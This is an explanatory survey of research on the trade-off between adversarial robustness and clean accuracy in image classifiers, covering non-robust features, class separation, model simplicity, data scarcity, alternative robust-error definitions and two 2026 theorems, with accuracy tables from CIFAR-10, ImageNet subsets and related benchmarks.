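To a person, the pictures in the new set look mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues trained a fresh network on this set in the standard way, then tested the network on ordinary images with their correct labels. The table shows the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which has a few broad classes of animal.

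| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the network learned something true about ordinary cats and dogs from the invisible alterations. With random labels, the alteration might also slightly strengthen a visible feature of the new class, and a follow-up study by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. The last row is the most convincing. All the dogs there might be labelled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call the dogs in the test set cats, and its accuracy would be very low.

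A further experiment removed fragile features instead. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same internal features for both. Standard training on the adjusted pictures, without any attacks, gave good clean accuracy and some robustness. Training on pictures made with a standard network also gave good clean accuracy, but almost no robustness.

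Some attacks do not rely on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" because they exploit a quirk of one network's parameters. Removing such a quirk need not reduce clean accuracy the way giving up a useful feature can.

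Even useful fragile features may be unnecessary. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features correct the strong one's mistakes, so ignoring them lowers accuracy. If robust features carried the same information, a classifier could ignore the fragile ones without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe data of this kind, on which standard training produces an accurate but fragile classifier and robust training produces one with perfect clean and robust accuracy. Their experiments on photographs show that fragile features are useful, but not whether they are necessary.

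### Classes that lie further apart than the attack can reach

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classes do not overlap the way the two classes in the artificial task do. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. An attacker can change two images into the same image only if the distance between them is at most twice the perturbation budget.

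| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

(The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures.)

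They then proved that if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, namely one that returns the label of the nearest class. An attack shorter than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others, so the label stays the same. The theorem does not apply to the artificial task, where the same input can occur with either label.

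The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence that photographs satisfy its condition, because the artificial task would pass the same test. Among 50,000 inputs drawn from that task, each with 3,072 weak features, any two with opposite labels will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, because there are so many features. Twice the attacker's budget is 0.22. The sample therefore looks well separated, even though the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on this task.

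Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the full distribution. They argue that images close to another class must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets, so high accuracy on those sets should be possible. But the classifier in their proof is defined using every image each class could produce, while a real one has to learn from examples.

Yang and colleagues blame the trade-off on the poor generalisation of current training methods. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave their network 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images but 83.5% on the test images, while standard training gave 100% and 93.8%. They tried to improve generalisation with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, this raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under 10-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%, but a standard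 network with dropout still had 96.7% clean accuracy. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and two of the methods tested lost some robust accuracy.

A robust classifier can also exist without any efficient way to learn it. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task where, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier even though one exists.

### Classifiers that are too simple

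Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, assumes that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on photographs, because people seem to manage both. The trade-off could then arise because current classifiers are too simple to do the same.

In Nakkiran's first example, each feature equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With 100,000 features, their sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the label and has a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost always correct. If an attacker can change each feature by 0.5, the sum can move by 50,000. Every linear classifier is vulnerable to this attack, and those that use more features are more accurate on clean inputs but easier to fool. A slightly more complex classifier avoids the trade-off by rounding each feature before summing, which also works on the two-valued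 data of Schmidt and colleagues.

In the second example, the input contains a long string of zeros and ones, and the label is a function of that string that takes exponentially many steps to compute. One extra feature also gives the label, but its signal is so weak that the attacker can erase it. A standard classifier uses this feature and makes no mistakes, but a robust one has to compute the function, which takes far more computation than rounding.

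Neither example contradicts Tsipras and colleagues, whose bound holds for classifiers of any complexity. The disagreement is about photographs. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than trained networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore fragile features that the networks use. If so, human performance is evidence that robust classifiers exist, but not that they can match the best clean accuracy.

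The experiments give limited support to Nakkiran's explanation. Among the 2021 networks trained on the same generated images, the larger ones were considerably more robust but recovered little of the lost clean accuracy.

### Too little data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) doubt that the trade-off arises mainly because models are too simple, since neural networks can fit attacked training images perfectly, and even images with random labels. They argue that the trade-off would disappear with unlimited data, and show how a shortage of data alone can cause it.

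Their simplest example uses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. When several sets of weights fit the data, training picks the smallest. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose correct answer is 1. Training returns (0, 0, 1), so the first weight is wrong by 1.

If we add a second input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both inputs are (½, ½, 1). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right before, is now wrong by ½. If the first coordinate of a typical input has variance 1 and the second has variance 9, the average squared error rises from 1 to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 2.5, so adding a correctly labelled example has made the model worse. The problem disappears when there are enough examples to determine all three weights.

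Attacked training images are extra examples with correct labels, and they too can push a model towards a worse solution when there is too little data to rule it out. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training, Carmon and colleagues' method that uses unlabelled images, prevents this in linear regression. The resulting model has no more clean error than the standard one, and its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes noiseless labels, attacks that never change the correct answer, and unlimited unlabelled inputs.

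They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. Every network in the table is a WideResNet-28-10, and robust accuracy is accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
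| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The clean-accuracy gap to a standard network trained on the same images fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points for PGD training and from 11.2 to 6.7 points for TRADES, while robust accuracy rose. Because the gap did not close, the guarantee from linear regression did not fully carry over. With smaller attack budgets, robust self-training had better clean accuracy than standard training at every dataset size tested.

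Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more training data can widen the difference in clean accuracy between adversarially trained and standard models. Their proofs cover ℓ∞ attacks on two simple kinds of data, one with normally distributed features and one with two-valued features. They also worked out whether and when further data starts to narrow the difference.

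The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues shows how the gap in clean accuracy can widen with more training data. Suppose a classifier estimates the weight of each weak feature by averaging over its training examples. With 10 examples, the estimates are so noisy that the weak features give only about 69% clean accuracy, while a robust classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95%. With 1,000 examples, the weak features give about 99.5%, so the robust classifier is 4.5 points behind, and on this task it stays behind however many more examples are added. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MNIST, where adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images and lowered it when there were many.

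Whether more data eventually closes the difference depends on the strength of the attack. According to Raghunathan and colleagues' summary, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), a follow-up to Chen and colleagues' paper, finds that the trade-off remains even with unlimited data if the attack is strong enough to change the true label. If the attack is weaker, the difference first grows with more data, then shrinks and finally vanishes. A difference that grows as data is added to a small dataset therefore does not prove that the trade-off is permanent.

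### A different definition of robust error

Another reply is to accept the mathematics but reject the usual definition of robust error, which requires a classifier to give an attacked image the label of the original. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) points out that, under this definition, even a model that gave the true probability of every label for every possible image would not have the lowest robust error. Near the border between two classes, those probabilities change within the attacker's budget, and the definition penalises the model for following them.

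The paper proposes a self-consistent robust error, SCORE, which compares the model's output on an altered image with the true label probabilities for that altered image. By this measure, a model that always outputs the true label probabilities has the lowest possible error on both clean and attacked images, and the trade-off disappears with unlimited data.

The new definition changes which answer counts as correct on the artificial task. After the attack, an input has the weak features of the opposite class, and almost every clean input like it has the opposite label, so SCORE counts the classifier's changed answer as correct. This is reasonable if the attacker has produced a real member of the other class, as attacks on CIFAR-10 sometimes do. It doesn't help when the attacked input still belongs to its original class, such as a stop sign that still looks like a stop sign.

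For images that people still recognise, the true label has not changed, and the two definitions should nearly agree. SCORE also depends on the true probabilities for altered photographs, which nobody knows, so any training method has to approximate them.

### Two theorems from October 2026

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, consider classifiers of unlimited complexity, which can divide the inputs between two labels in any way at all. They compare the division with the lowest clean error, called the Bayes classifier, with the one that has the lowest robust error at budget ε. They proved that the distance between the two boundaries is at most

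C · √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, or C · ε if it is smooth

where C does not depend on ε. The theorem assumes that every input has some chance of occurring and that the densities of the two classes vary continuously. The difference between those densities must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The bound holds within any bounded region of inputs.

"Geometric accuracy" here means the distance between the two classifiers' boundaries, not an error rate. But a small distance also means a small loss of clean accuracy, because the classifiers disagree only in a thin band around the Bayes boundary, where both labels are almost equally likely. For a fixed task that meets the assumptions, the loss approaches zero as the attacker's budget does.

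The theorem is much weaker for photographs, which have thousands of dimensions and fixed perturbation budgets. In the smooth case, C typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the number of dimensions times ε is about 96, while no two images can differ by more than 1 in any value, so the bound is uninformative unless the remaining constant is tiny. A version for finite data needs at least about (1/ε)^(3d/2) training examples, a number with more than 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10.

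Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier ones about classifiers of low complexity, among which they include the 2018 bound by Tsipras and colleagues. But that bound covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because they assume different attack budgets. In the artificial task, an attacker limited to much less than η could not reverse the weak features, and the trade-off would largely disappear.

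The other theorem gives a condition under which the trade-off is permanent. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified form of the networks behind language models. The network reads a few labelled examples of a new task and then labels another input, without changing its parameters. Each task has two classes with normally distributed inputs. The tasks share means and variances but differ by a random rotation. The attacker may move the input to be labelled by a limited ℓ2 distance.

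Kumano proved that a deep enough network, adversarially trained on many such tasks, approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new ones, even though it is given only clean examples of them. If the directions that separate the classes do not all have the same variance, a network with standard training does not approach that accuracy. In that case, the adversarially trained network also loses some clean accuracy, even with unlimited training tasks and examples. If the variances are all equal, it loses none.

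The formulas for the two ideal classifiers explain the condition. Let μᵢ be half the distance between the class means in direction i, and λᵢ the variance there. The best weights are

for clean accuracy: μᵢ / λᵢ

for robust accuracy: μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where τ grows with the attacker's budget. If every λᵢ is the same, adding τ shrinks all the weights by the same factor and changes no answers. If they differ, the robust classifier gives relatively less weight to directions with low variance. Those directions are precise on clean data, but an attacker can easily overwhelm a small difference between the means.

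Suppose there are two directions, with μ = 2 and λ = 1 in the first, and μ = 0.3 and λ = 0.01 in the second. The best clean classifier weights the second direction 15 times as heavily as the first. Its accuracy is 99.98% on clean inputs but 8% under attacks of length 0.6. The best robust classifier gives the second direction about half the weight of the first, and has 98.5% clean accuracy and 93.0% robust accuracy. Even with perfect knowledge of the data, achieving this robustness lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

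Kumano also tested ordinary six-layer transformers on classifying photographs into two classes. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These experiments used limited data, so they cannot show that the loss of clean accuracy on photographs would persist with more data.

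### Which tasks would keep a cost with unlimited data

With unlimited data and model size, the only remaining gap would be the difference in clean accuracy between the most accurate possible classifier and the most robust possible one. Nakkiran's first example has no such gap, because rounding recovers everything the attacker hides. The task of Tsipras and colleagues has one because the weak features contain information that the strong feature lacks, and the attacker can reverse all of it. For a real task, the gap depends on how much information about the label exists only in patterns that the attacker can reverse.

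The loss of clean accuracy depends on the kind and size of attack. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues measured 99.31% clean accuracy with standard training, 99.36% after adversarial training with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 97.37% with changes of up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.2% with standard training, then 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with changes of up to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. In Raghunathan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, training against rotations and small shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and to 95.8% with unlabelled images. A rotated photograph keeps nearly all of its fine detail, which pixel changes can disguise.

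For photographs under the usual pixel attacks, nobody knows how much of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training is lost permanently. The most direct test would train matched pairs of standard and adversarially trained networks on ever larger datasets and check whether the difference in clean accuracy approaches zero or levels off above it. In Raghunathan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the difference shrank as the labelled training set grew, but the dataset has only 50,000 training images, too few to show where the difference would stop shrinking.

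At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, the trade-off is probably avoidable for some images but not for others. People can still correctly label about 90% of the attacked images, and for most of those, more data and larger networks could in principle prevent the loss of clean accuracy. Where the attack changes the class, a classifier that keeps the original label may have to mislabel some clean images that look like the altered ones.
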